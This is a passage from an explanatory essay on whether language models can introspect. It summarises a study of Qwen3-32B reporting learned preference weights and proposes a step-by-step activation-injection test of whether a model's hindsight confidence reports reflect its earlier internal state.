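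Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied something closer to an ordinary decision. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had random weights for five features, such as noise and price. The model was shown which choices were correct but not the weights. In a separate conversation, it had to state how heavily it had weighed each feature. It could not have worked this out from common sense, because the weights were random, or from its earlier choices, because they were not in the conversation.

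| Correlation | Training step 1,000 | Training step 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices with the hidden weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Stated weights with the model's actual choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model learned to make the decisions long before it could describe them, and it was never trained to describe them. A model may therefore make a judgement reliably without being able to report how it does so. The delay did not appear in Gemma 4 31B, and it was much smaller when Qwen could reason before reporting.

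Atkinson and colleagues then tested whether the choices and the reports shared a mechanism. They trained 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, but only one model in each pair described its choices accurately. For every model, they estimated how much each added component contributed to choosing ($c$) and to reporting ($r$), and compared the two patterns:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{c \cdot r}{\lVert c \rVert\,\lVert r \rVert}$$

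The average score was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate group, reporting and choosing both relied most on layer 38. In the other group, reporting still relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49, which may be too late for the reporting mechanism to use. The two groups' scores overlap, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's report is ungrounded. The reports also concerned lasting preferences stored in the weights, whereas confidence about a chemistry question is a passing state.

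### A hindsight test that would meet the criteria

None of these studies asked a model how confident it had been before it saw an answer. Their methods can be combined into a test that does:

1. Choose several hundred short factual questions, since a probe can partly predict success on these before the model answers. Use one batch of fresh calls to find questions that range from nearly always wrong to nearly always right.

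2. Measure the foresight estimate in a new batch. With 100 fresh calls per question, the share of correct answers has a standard error of at most 5 points. In other fresh calls, ask, "When you first read this question, how likely were you to answer it correctly?" This shows what the wording does when there is no solution.

3. Send the question followed by the true answer, a plausible false answer or a neutral sentence, then ask for the same number. The question must come first, so that its activations can't reflect the answer. No earlier estimate should appear in the conversation, or the model could copy it.

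4. Test for privileged access. Measure the foresight estimates of a near-twin (OLMo 2 comes in versions trained from different random starting points), and train a classifier to predict the tested model's estimates from the question text. Then fit

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 f_i + \beta_2 g_i + \beta_3 t_i + \varepsilon_i$$

   where, for question $i$, $y_i$ is the hindsight report, $f_i$ the model's own foresight estimate, $g_i$ the twin's estimate, $t_i$ the classifier's prediction and $\varepsilon_i$ the remaining error. Privileged access requires $\beta_1$ to be above zero. Noisy estimates can hide a real effect, which is another reason to use many calls.

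5. Test for causal dependence. Inject a low-confidence pattern while the model processes the question, and switch it off before the solution. In separate calls without a solution, measure how far the injection lowers the foresight estimate. The share of this change that reaches the report is

$$G = \frac{y_{\text{injected}} - y}{f_{\text{injected}} - f}$$

If the injection lowers the foresight estimate from 60% to 40% and the report from 65% to 50%, $G$ is 0.75. If the report did not depend on the earlier state, $G$ would be 0.

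6. Test whether the model represents the state as its own earlier confidence. Ask three different questions in separate calls, and compare an injection at the question with one after the solution. The expected pattern is:

| Question to the model | Injection at the question | Injection after the solution |
|---|---|---|
| How sure were you before? | Lower | No change |
| How sure are you now? | Little change | Lower |
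| How likely is another model to know this? | No change | No change |

If the third answer falls as much as the first, the injection probably just made the question look harder. If an injection after the solution lowers the first answer, the model is reporting its present state or simulating itself when asked.

7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 with no injection and with random patterns that disrupt the output equally. Also add a remark after the solution, such as "You probably had no idea." It gives no information about the earlier state, so it should not change the first answer.

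8. Train one copy of the model to report injected changes in its confidence, and test it on new questions and new patterns. If this copy fails too, a failure by the original model says little, because the test may be unable to detect success.

9. If the original model passes, look for the components that affect both its foresight estimate and its report. Swapping their outputs between runs with high and low confidence should change both.

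To pass, a model would need to show the pattern in step 6 and a mean hindsight shift close to zero for both true and false answers. The researcher should set the margins in advance. A model's reports could show the pattern and still shift towards the disclosed answer, which would mean that they draw on the earlier state but are biased.

Steps 5 to 9 require access to the activations, which outside researchers have only for open models. For a commercial model, they can run the first three steps and check whether the hindsight shift grows when the solution comes before the question. It should grow if the model had been drawing on its earlier state.
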